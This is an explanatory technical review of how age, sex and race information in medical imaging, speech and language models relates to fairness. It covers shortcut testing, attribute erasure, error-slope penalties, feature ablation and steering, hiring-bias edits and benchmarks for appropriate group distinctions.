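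The touch-and-motion model is weaker evidence of entanglement than the researchers suggest. Variable elimination, which discards the parts of a representation most associated with gender, nearly quadrupled the error rate. But the adversarial method hid gender better on the same model and hardly raised the error rate, so most of that increase came from the choice of method. The touch-only model is better evidence. Gender could still be predicted with at least 59% accuracy after each of the four methods, and the method that lowered this accuracy furthest more than tripled the error rate. Even there, a better method might do more, since the researchers inferred entanglement from how these four performed.

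A developer can look for overlap before choosing a method, for example by checking whether the directions that predict the attribute also predict the task. When the attribute is age and the task is predicting disease, any accurate model will probably have some overlap.

### Telling a forced cost from an avoidable one

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive a limit that helps to separate the two. Write *T* for a group's true-positive rate and *F* for its false-positive rate. The share of the group that a model flags is *πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*. Subtracting the younger group's share from the older group's gives

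*s*₁ − *s*₀ = *π*₁(*T*₁ − *T*₀) + (1 − *π*₁)(*F*₁ − *F*₀) + (*π*₁ − *π*₀)(*T*₀ − *F*₀).

The last bracket, *T*₀ − *F*₀, measures how well the model separates sick from healthy patients, which they call its signal. It follows that

|*π*₁ − *π*₀| × signal ≤ gap in flag rates + the larger of the gaps in *T* and *F*.

A model can therefore keep its signal only by allowing some gap between the groups. The clinic's perfect test has a signal of 1, a gap of 0.30 in flag rates and no gap in *T* or *F*, so it is exactly at the limit. Flagging 25 patients in each group closes the gap in flag rates, but the clinic then detects all the sick younger patients and only 25 of the 40 sick older ones, a gap of 0.375 in true-positive rates.

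Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of eraser on Adult, the Florida reoffending data and Californian income data. In most settings, the erasers kept far less signal than the limit allows for the gaps that remained, so they lost more than their level of fairness required. Choosing thresholds separately for each group, with some randomness, came much closer to the limit. But this method can't fully replace erasers, because it requires knowing each person's group and protects only one decision.

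For a given test, a developer can measure the unavoidable loss of accuracy by finding the most accurate decision rule that satisfies the chosen criterion. The clinic's imperfect test, which is right for 90% of both sick and healthy patients, flags 42 older and 18 younger patients and makes 20 errors. Under demographic parity, the clinic makes the fewest errors, about 37, by flagging 18 patients in each group and choosing the older 18 at random from the 42 who tested positive. If an eraser applied to the same test results led to 60 errors, about 17 of the 40 extra errors would be due to parity and about 23 to the eraser.

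Better engineering could recover the 23 but not the 17, which follow from the difference in disease rates and the limits of the test. The 17 would shrink if the clinic tolerated a gap in flag rates, and would disappear if it required class-conditional invariance instead, because the test already has the same error rates at both ages. But that requirement unavoidably reduces accuracy when age would improve the prediction, as with the faint shadow.

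## Does storing age make medical models unfair?

Many medical image models store information about age, and many also make more errors for some age groups than for others, but the stored information may not cause the errors. A model might miss disease in younger patients because it treats a young-looking chest as evidence of health, in which case removing age would help. It might instead miss disease because it saw few sick young people in training or because their disease looks different, and removing age would not fix either problem.

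### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues designed shortcut testing to tell these explanations apart. Earlier work on shortcuts treated any influence of the attribute on predictions as a fault, because it assumed that the attribute had no real link to the disease. Age does have such links, so the researchers define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes the model's fairness without considerably improving its accuracy. The user decides how much improvement is considerable. A model may therefore use age legitimately, but age becomes a shortcut if, for instance, the model gives it too much weight and neglects clearer evidence.

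The test compares many networks that differ in how strongly they encode age:

1. Add a second prediction layer that estimates age from the same representation as the disease layer.
2. Multiply the corrections that this layer sends back to the rest of the network by a factor between −0.1 and 0.1. A positive factor makes the representation encode more age, and a negative one makes it encode less.
3. Train five networks at each of 25 factors, or 125 in all.
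4. Probe each frozen network for age and record the average error.
5. Check whether the networks that encode more age are less fair.

To measure fairness, the researchers fit two logistic curves to each network's yes-or-no predictions, one for how the true-positive rate changes with age and one for the false-positive rate. They then average the absolute values of the two slopes. An average slope of *s* per year changes the odds of a positive prediction by a factor of *e*^(10*s*) per decade. For example, a slope of 0.0384 gives a factor of 1.47, which they report as a 47% disparity per decade. A change of that size would raise a true-positive rate of 50% to about 60%.

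This measure counts every difference in error rates as unfair, even one that comes from a useful age prior. For example, the model that combines the faint shadow with age would look very unfair, although it makes fewer errors than one that ignores age. The accuracy condition in the definition could exempt such a model, but the statistical test uses only encoding and fairness, after excluding networks below a minimum AUROC. The user has to judge separately whether age made the networks more accurate.

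### Effusion in three versions of the data

Brown and colleagues ran the test on chest X-rays with and without effusion. They also made a biased version of the training data, by dropping mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and a balanced version, by doing the reverse. The AUROC and disparity below are for ordinary networks without an age layer. The last column gives the rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness across the whole set of networks, and a positive value is the sign of a shortcut. (The researchers correlate unfairness with the error in estimating age, which reverses the sign.)

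| Training data | Mean age with and without effusion | AUROC | Disparity per decade | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 and 48.2 | 0.882 | 12% | 0.22 |
| Biased | 55.8 and 44.6 | 0.901 | 49% | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 50.1 and 50.0 | 0.883 | 2% | −0.12 (not significant) |

The original data produced a weak shortcut, and suppressing age made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate. With the biased data, which produced a strong shortcut, suppressing age roughly halved the disparity and lowered AUROC only slightly. The networks trained on biased data had a higher AUROC, but this was misleading because it fell when the test patients did not have the same artificial age gap.

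The amount of age information a probe would find in a network was a poor predictor of its fairness. Among networks with similar amounts, whose age estimates were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, the 24 trained on balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade, while the 43 trained on biased data averaged 47%.

Balancing the data therefore made the networks much fairer without removing information about age from them, and it did not lower AUROC. But the original age gap was only three years, so balancing removed little real association between age and disease. It may do more harm where that association is stronger. At a clinic where disease is four times as common in older patients, for example, a model trained on balanced data would tend to underestimate their risk unless someone recalibrated it.

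The biased data also produced shortcuts for atelectasis and for the label covering any abnormality. But on the original data, age encoding had no systematic effect on fairness for atelectasis. For abnormality, the networks that encoded more information about age were fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that these networks may have used age too little, in which case erasing it would have made them less fair.

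### Acne and enlarged hearts

The researchers next tested a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the network encoded age strongly. It was much less likely to detect acne in older patients. The average slope was between 0.058 and 0.076, higher than for the biased effusion data. At 0.076, the odds of detecting acne fall by 53% with each additional decade of age.

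One would expect a shortcut under these conditions, yet changing how strongly the model encoded age did not systematically change its fairness. The correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), which does not rule out a small effect. Brown and colleagues list other possible causes of such disparities, including too few examples from some groups, disease that looks different across groups, and unreliable diagnoses. If the training data includes too few older patients with acne, adding photographs of them might help even if erasing age would not.

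The researchers got a different result for race when they trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from Stanford. In that data, 19.8% of images of Black patients and 11.5% of images of white patients had the enlarged heart label. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have less equal error rates, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the ordinary ones, so there was no benefit to justify using race as a shortcut. In this case, the test supports reducing the encoding of race even though the disease rates in the data differed.

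Shortcut testing can detect a shortcut but can't measure how much harm it does. It needs an intervention that widely varies how strongly the model encodes age, and enough patients of every age to measure errors reliably. In a simulation that used the colour of a small square as the protected attribute, the test detected the shortcut in all 50 runs where colour was strongly linked to the label, and raised false alarms in 3 of 50 runs where colour was only weakly linked to it.

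### Fairness at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues found more support for removing demographic information. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering every combination of four findings, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. Two of the methods used an adversary to remove the attribute. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often the network missed disease. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 percentage points.

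Networks that encoded age more strongly had larger gaps in error rates between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for the label "no finding" and 0.81 for an enlarged heart. Several methods, including adversarial removal, could nearly close a 20-point gap for enlarged hearts while keeping a similar AUROC. However, for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps between age groups in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85.

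The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. Fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. The correlation between them was 0.98 for effusion and age, but negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute. A developer who has only Boston data therefore needs another way to choose a network. The researchers compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of collection, finding and attribute, considering only networks with an AUROC close to the best. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps at the new sites than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. Of the six training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap.

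The statistical evidence for the selection rule is weaker than the reported *p*-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on 42 combinations could not produce a value that small, so the researchers probably applied the test to their 1,000 random resamples of those combinations. If so, the *p*-value depends largely on how many resamples they drew. Low encoding may still do better on average, but it may not in some of the 42 combinations.

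Differences between hospitals could explain the benefit. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists how common each finding was by age.

| Finding | Boston, 18–40 | Boston, 80–100 | Stanford, 18–40 | Stanford, 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 8.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 44.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 6.8% | 22.9% | 9.1% | 17.9% |
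| Pneumothorax | 3.6% | 3.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |

Effusion was nearly four times as common in the oldest patients as in the youngest in Boston, but only 1.6 times as common at Stanford. A network that learned the Boston pattern would exaggerate the effect of age at Stanford. Ageing presumably affects the lungs similarly in both places, so much of the difference probably comes from who gets an X-ray and how each hospital's reports become labels. Storing less age information would protect against such local patterns, as the theory of distribution shift predicts, but it could also remove the part of the link between age and effusion that holds everywhere.

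The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Brown and colleagues show that developers cannot judge how fair a network is from how strongly it encodes age when the training data or the task changes. Yang and colleagues compare networks trained on the same data for the same task. In that setting, Brown and colleagues also found that networks that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair for effusion. This relationship was strong in their biased data and weak in their original data, so the strong correlations in the Boston data may reflect how closely disease there follows age.

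The studies did find opposite results for general abnormality. More age encoding went with more unfairness in the Boston study but with less in Brown and colleagues' original data, where patients with and without a finding differed in age by only 2.5 years. The studies also measured unfairness differently. Brown and colleagues changed the encoding directly, while much of the variation in the Boston study came from training settings that could affect encoding and fairness separately.

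If the goal is equal error rates, it is therefore reasonable to choose between equally accurate networks for unfamiliar hospitals by picking the one that encodes age least. This does not justify erasing age everywhere. Yang and colleagues say that if an attribute directly causes disease, a model's reliance on it should match the true causal effect.

### Medical foundation models

No one appears to have published a full shortcut test on a medical foundation model, but several studies from 2026 cover parts of the question. Askari and Golnari took the representations that two such models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, produced for Stanford X-rays, applied LEACE to them, and trained small neural networks on the edited representations. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier reports no finding for patients who have one, and compared each age group with patients aged 60 to 80.

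| Gap in underdiagnosis (points) | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |

Erasure helped younger patients, whose disease the classifiers had missed most often. For BiomedCLIP, however, it moved patients over 80 from 2.7 points less underdiagnosis than the comparison group to 3.5 points more. Erasure also lowered AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The researchers erased age, sex and race together, so the study does not isolate the effect of age.

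The results also support the view that encoding is a poor measure of unfairness. Sex was easier to read from both models than age or race, yet the gaps between the sexes were close to zero before and after erasure. The age gaps followed a different pattern on a second X-ray collection. Erasure did not make it harder for an attacker to tell whose X-rays had been used for training.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, separate two sources of unequal errors. A model may be worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in some groups, in which case it needs to be improved or replaced. Or it may rank patients equally well in every group but give one group higher scores overall, which changing the threshold can fix. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers from nine public image models and compared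 groups within each hospital.

Differences between racial groups came from the classification threshold. None of the 117 classifiers had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital that recorded race, although the tests could have missed moderate differences. False-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The same pattern appeared in classifiers built on an untrained network with random weights, so it does not depend on what a foundation model has learned.

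Within hospitals, false-positive rates varied significantly by age in 116 classifiers, and AUROC in 64. Separate thresholds for each age group would therefore not be enough for many of these models, because thresholds don't change how well a model ranks patients. The study did not test whether erasing age would improve the ranking, and the acne results are a reason to test this before assuming it would.

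Automated audits can fail to distinguish a model that encodes an attribute from one that uses it as a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 detectors and defines a shortcut as any information about the attribute that remains once the true outcome is known, which includes information a model never uses. On Stanford X-rays, six or seven detectors flagged age in each of seven image models. But three of the 13 flag a shortcut even in data that has none, and only three or four of the other ten flagged age.

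High encoding of a protected attribute may not come from medical training. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) notes that Glocker and colleagues found larger differences by race in a foundation model's representations than in those of a network trained for a single disease. The single-disease network encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs.

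### Flattening the age trend in errors

If unfairness depends on how a model uses age, a developer can target the model's errors without changing its representation. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, by Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, proposed such a method in May 2026. For each image, the method computes the error *g* = |*p* − *y*|, where *p* is the predicted risk and *y* is the true label. After one pass through the training data, average error changed almost linearly with age, falling among sick patients and rising among healthy ones, as one would expect of a network that treats old age as a sign of disease.

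The method penalises the slopes of these lines. It rescales age to run from 0 to 1 and adds a term to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + *λ*(*C*₁*β*₁² + *C*₀*β*₀²).

Here *β*₁ is the slope of error against age among the sick patients in a training batch, *β*₀ is the slope among the healthy ones, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The factors *C*₁ and *C*₀ shrink the penalty when the range of ages in a batch is too narrow to estimate a slope reliably. Patients whose errors lie far from the general trend count for less, so a few unusual cases do not dominate.

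Suppose three sick patients at ages 0, 0.5 and 1 on this scale have errors of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The slope is −0.4 and its square is 0.16. If all three errors were 0.4, the slope and the penalty would be zero. They would also be zero if the errors were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, so the method allows a model to treat middle-aged patients differently from younger and older ones. The researchers allow this deliberately because complex effects of age may be medically useful.

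They compared the method with ordinary training and with adversarial removal of age, while increasing the age difference between training and test patients. The table shows the disparity per decade, calculated as in Brown and colleagues' study.

| Task and method | Same ages | Moderate shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, ordinary training | 32.2% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Enlarged heart, adversarial removal | 21.7% | 31.0% | 32.2% |
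| Enlarged heart, slope penalty | 17.7% | 21.3% | 23.5% |
| Effusion, ordinary training | 17.6% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Effusion, adversarial removal | 11.8% | 13.0% | 17.6% |
| Effusion, slope penalty | 7.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% |

Adversarial removal lost almost all of its benefit under the strong shift, so removing an attribute does not necessarily make a model robust to new populations. The slope penalty kept most of its benefit under the same shift. It lowered AUROC by less than 0.004 on average.

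However, the evaluation favours the method because the measure of disparity, like the method, detects only a steady rise or fall in errors with age. It would miss errors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 as age increases. Kurian and colleagues also do not report how much age information either method left in the representation, so the results do not show that keeping age made the difference.

The method also does not avoid the conflict between equal error rates and calibration. A sick patient's error is 1 minus the risk score, so a flat line means sick patients' average scores do not rise or fall steadily with age. This resembles the fourth view's condition, but it applies to average scores rather than the whole representation. It can also rule out a useful age prior, as that condition can.

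### Dementia and speech

The same problem arises with language. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture or talking about their lives. Sex is a risk factor for dementia, but men and women may also describe the same picture differently, and a model can wrongly treat those differences as signs of illness. The researchers accept that the difference in risk is clinically meaningful but don't want predictions from speech to depend on it.

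Their main method, Dual Filter, looks for the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that carry information about gender:

1. Train one copy of BERT to detect dementia.
2. Train another copy to predict the speaker's gender, using only healthy speakers, as CF-Net does for age.
3. List the weights that changed most in each copy.
4. In the dementia model, set to zero the weights on both lists, or only those on the gender list alone.

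To test it, they resampled the data so that about 17% of the women and 83% of the men in the training set had dementia, and reversed these figures in the test set. The original model's false-positive rates for men and women differed by 22 percentage points. Setting the weights that appeared on both lists to zero reduced the gap to 3 points. Accuracy, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve (where 1 is perfect), fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The smaller gap suggests that the model had mixed gender with dementia in the shared weights, but it kept most of its ability to detect dementia without them.

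This shows that the method can remove a misleading cue, because the link between gender and dementia was artificial in the training data and reversed in the test data. The experiment did not test what happens to a real difference in risk, whose direction would be the same in both sets. The researchers also compared error rates only among healthy speakers, so the method might still miss dementia more often in one sex. The picture-description data came from only 290 people, so the resampled sets contained many duplicates.

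Sheng and colleagues infer that gender misleads the model, partly because the model performed differently for men and women even on balanced data. The acne study is a reason for caution about this inference, since a model can perform unequally without using the attribute as a shortcut. Adapting shortcut testing to speech, by comparing many models that encode gender to different degrees, could show how much of the gap depends on gender information.

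## Can bias be removed from language models without removing facts about groups?

A language model uses the same representation of a person to answer many kinds of questions, so an edit meant to improve one answer can make another worse. For example, removing information about sex to make advice about hiring engineers fairer may also change an answer about the risk of prostate cancer.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, set out what a more selective edit would have to do. Let *f* be one quantity that the model computes internally. Its effect on a task *T* is

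effect(*T*, *f*) = log P(answer | *f* as computed) − log P(answer | *f* set to 0).

For example, if switching *f* off lowers the probability of the answer "male" from 0.8 to 0.5, the effect is log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.47. A selective edit would bring the effect to zero on tasks where the attribute is irrelevant and preserve it on tasks where the attribute matters. Path-specific fairness requires a similar separation between causal pathways rather than tasks.

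### Features and edits

Each number inside a language model usually helps to represent many things at once, so switching one off has side effects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the representation *h* in terms that people can interpret more easily:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f*, called a feature, measures how strongly that direction is present. There may be thousands of features, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given word. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active, but the name can be misleading. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found that a feature listed in a public catalogue as "vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on mentions of heart-valve replacements in hospital notes.

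Researchers can ablate a feature by setting its value to zero, or steer the model by raising that value. In activation patching, they copy internal values from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. All three edits take place while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged.

### Stereotypes and name recognition

Shan and Mueller tested whether ablation could reduce stereotypes without making a model worse at recognising which groups names belong to. They asked Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, to label each word in lists of eight. The model labelled 400 first names by race or sex, which the researchers counted as legitimate recognition, and 41 professions by race, sex or level of education.

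They measured bias by comparing *P*(*c*), the share of a profession's answers in category *c*, with a reference share *R*(*c*):

KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*)/*R*(*c*)).

The result is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The reference shares were equal across groups for race and sex, and came from official American statistics for education.

The researchers chose features either by attribution, taking those with the largest estimated effect on the answer, or by correlation, taking those whose activity most closely tracks the group label. In each case they ablated the top 100 features in every layer.

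| Task used to choose features | Method | Accuracy on names | Change in profession bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of names | Attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Race of names | Attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race of names | Correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | +11.1% |
| Education of professions | Attribution | not applicable | +75.5% |
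| Education of professions | Correlation | not applicable | −30.7% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that stereotypes and recognition can be separated. For race, a third of the measured bias disappeared and the model still recognised nearly all the names. Ablating the features that tracked race most closely made the bias worse, so, as in the X-ray models, how strongly a feature encoded race was a poor guide to how the model used it. The reduction in racial bias is also an average across jobs. Bias fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

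Education resembles age and disease more closely, because lawyers need more schooling than janitors. After ablation by attribution, the model answered "bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. Its answers for teachers went from 75% bachelor's and 25% master's to 100% bachelor's. For counsellors, the share of master's degrees fell from three quarters to zero. The edit removed information that the model needed to tell professions apart.

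Ablation by correlation brought the answers closer to the official figures on average, but it may also have made some answers less accurate. Before the edit, the model always assigned lawyers a doctoral degree, and afterward it did so only 43% of the time. This change was probably an error, because American lawyers normally hold a professional doctorate.

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition rely on independent mechanisms, but one of their checks weakens this conclusion. When they had the model write the label before the word instead of after it, every ablation aimed at race lowered accuracy on names and increased bias. The ablated features may therefore be partly specific to the task's format. Many of those with the largest effects responded to dates, numbers and computer code. The researchers interpret them as signs of formal language that the model associates with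 competence, but such features might also help it format a list neatly.

Ablation by attribution also made the model's output about 30% less predictable to another language model, a sign of poorer formatting. The race edit in the second row made it only 3.4% less predictable.

The edits did help on a different test, in which the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. On 240 sentences that contradict a stereotype about an occupation, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% after ablating features chosen by attribution. Other ways of choosing the features did almost as well.

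### Sex and race in clinical text

Stereotypes in medicine often exaggerate real differences. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B, an open model, to write short descriptions of imaginary patients. The table compares these patients with figures from American studies.

| Disease | Group | Share of imaginary patients | Share of real patients |
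|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | Women | 94% | 76% |
| Sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) | Women | 98% | 64% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black patients | 69% | 38% |
| Hepatitis B | Asian patients | 74% | 21% |

An edit that made all groups equally common would also be wrong. For multiple sclerosis, the correct share of women is 76%, not 50%.

The researchers found that one middle layer largely determined the imaginary patient's sex. They copied the internal values for the word "Male" from the prompt "The patient is Male" into the last part of the disease's name. At double strength, this edit made every patient with either disease male and left the text fluent, but it did not restore the true proportions of male and female patients.

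Values copied from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer had the same effect. They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about workers such as nurses and secretaries. The model therefore seems to use overlapping representations of sex for an anatomical fact and for a stereotype about jobs. Erasing those representations everywhere could damage the model's knowledge of the fact, though Ahsan and colleagues did not test this.

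Race was harder to change than sex. Patching a single layer had less effect, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is spread across more layers.

The researchers also used patching to look for hidden influences on a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed their sex, and then assigned a sex or race inside the model. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.3 points more often for Black patients than for white ones. Doctors do diagnose depression more often in women, so the gap between women and men could partly reflect a real difference in rates. Applying such a rate to an individual raises the same moral question as using age as a prior.

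Ahsan and Wallace found facts and stereotypes mixed within a single feature. They searched two sizes of Gemma-2 for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white from hospital notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In the smaller model, this feature responded to "African American" and to complications of pregnancy that are more common among Black women, but also to cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds. Ablating it would therefore affect how the model represents the patient's racial identity and a medical pattern, as well as a stigma.

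Steering showed that the feature influenced the models' answers. When the researchers raised it, the share of patients judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients changed the share by at most 9 points. The models' stated reasons never mentioned race, so a doctor who checked only those would not have noticed its influence.

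The researchers then tried to reduce the bias. On the simple task of inventing a patient, ablating the feature worked better than adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Black patients before | With the instruction | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

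Ablation had much less effect on realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models real hospital summaries, stated that the patient was Black or white, and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. In another task, the models decided whether to give a patient pain relief. Ablating seven or nine features related to race changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3% and slightly narrowed the racial gap in two of five comparisons. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five, but overcorrected in the case of cocaine.

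The researchers wanted only to stop race from affecting an answer that should depend on the patient's own history. They did not aim for demographic parity, because relevant medical facts can be associated with race. They suggest that a long clinical note spreads information about race across many medical concepts, and that editing cannot remove this information without harming the model. The edit may also have been too weak, since it changed only a few features, mostly in one layer, although extending it to five layers did not help.

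### Hiring

Hiring is a simpler case because race and sex are meant to be irrelevant. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In this simple set-up, interview rates differed little between groups.

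Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also became biased. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and they persisted after the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from the company description.

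As in the clinical study, the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

They then edited four open models as follows:

1. Average the internal values for texts about each of two groups, such as Black and white people.
2. Take the difference between the averages, divide each entry by that entry's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u*.
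3. Find *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*.
4. At every word and in every layer, replace the internal values *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*u*·*v* − *b*)*u*.

After the last step, *u*·*v*′ equals *b* for everyone. For example, if the groups average 3 and 1 along *u*, the midpoint is 2, and a résumé at 2.8 moves to 2. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving usable answers. Like linear erasure, the method can miss information that lies in other directions or in nonlinear patterns.

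The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned a historically Black or mostly white college, even though the researchers had found the directions using names and explicit labels. This is good evidence that the edit blocked an influence of race that deleting names would not have blocked.

The models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Most of these questions do not depend on anybody's race or sex, so a model could lose the fact that a disease is more common in women and still get nearly the same score.

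These results seem to conflict with those of Ahsan and Wallace, who found that an instruction reduced bias more reliably than an internal edit. But the hiring edit was much broader. It acted in every layer and used the whole difference between two groups instead of a few chosen features. The weak results on clinical tasks therefore do not prove that race cannot be removed there. A broader edit might have worked, but it would also have been more likely to remove medical facts.

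A company can apply such an edit when it screens candidates and switch it off when the same model answers medical questions. Switching is harder for a general assistant, which may receive both kinds of request in one conversation.

### Measuring the loss of facts

A test of whether a model has lost facts about groups needs questions on which the groups differ. In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) built such a test from statements like "My mom gives birth to me". Their retention score is the share of these statements on which a model makes the same prediction before and after debiasing.

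They also proposed a method called FAST. It finds the layer that contributes most to a biased prediction and adds a small network there, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Training minimises

gap + 40 × (change on the same prompts) + 0.1 × (change on neutral prompts).

The gap is the difference in probability between a stereotyped statement and its counterpart about another group. The other two terms penalise changes to the model's other predictions.

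The table gives results for gender in BERT. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotyped option as more likely, so 50 is ideal.

| Method | Stereotype score | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 60.3 | 100% |
| Extra training on text with swapped gender words | 59.6 | 75.0% |
| Prompts chosen to expose and reduce bias | 59.7 | 58.3% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 56.7 | 66.7% |
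| FAST without the penalty on the same prompts | 50.0 | 43.8% |
| FAST | 51.2 | 95.8% |

The older methods changed between a quarter and two fifths of the factual predictions and left most of the bias in place. Without its main penalty, FAST also changed most of the factual predictions. A method can therefore reduce stereotypes and keep many facts, but it may need explicit training to do so. A high retention score alone does not show that a method reduces bias, since iterative nullspace projection retained every fact when it targeted race but did not reduce the bias.

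FAST did less well on Llama-2 7B, the largest language model Chen and colleagues tested. The stereotype score fell from 66.3 to 55.7, and 78.6% of factual predictions stayed the same. The retention score is also flawed because it counts corrected mistakes as losses. These models are all old now, and the facts tested are common knowledge rather than the disease rates or drug doses a doctor would need.

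Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any distinction between groups as a fault. Their own benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the rest.

Four of the sets are factual. One covers which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, and another covers American law, which allows a synagogue to restrict its search for a director to Jewish candidates. The other four depend on values. One includes a question about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American. Critics can dispute the answers in these four sets by rejecting the values behind them, but disputes about the factual sets depend on evidence.

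The benchmark has two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of correct distinctions divided by the sum of that number and the number of distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike. Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and draws a distinction in 200 questions where it shouldn't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75.

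In late 2024, the researchers tested ten models from the Llama-3.1, Mistral, Gemma-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on this one. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

Instructing models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. The effect was larger on questions about values, but the instruction also changed correct factual answers. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The model presumably still contained the fact, since the instruction did not alter its weights, but users would not have received it. Instructing models to pay more attention to differences made them distinguish between groups where they should not have.

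In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) argue that the low scores arise because models default to equal treatment, the simpler rule, even though they can recognise relevant differences. Their method makes a model decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment before it answers the question. They tested it on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. It gave higher difference awareness than all four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

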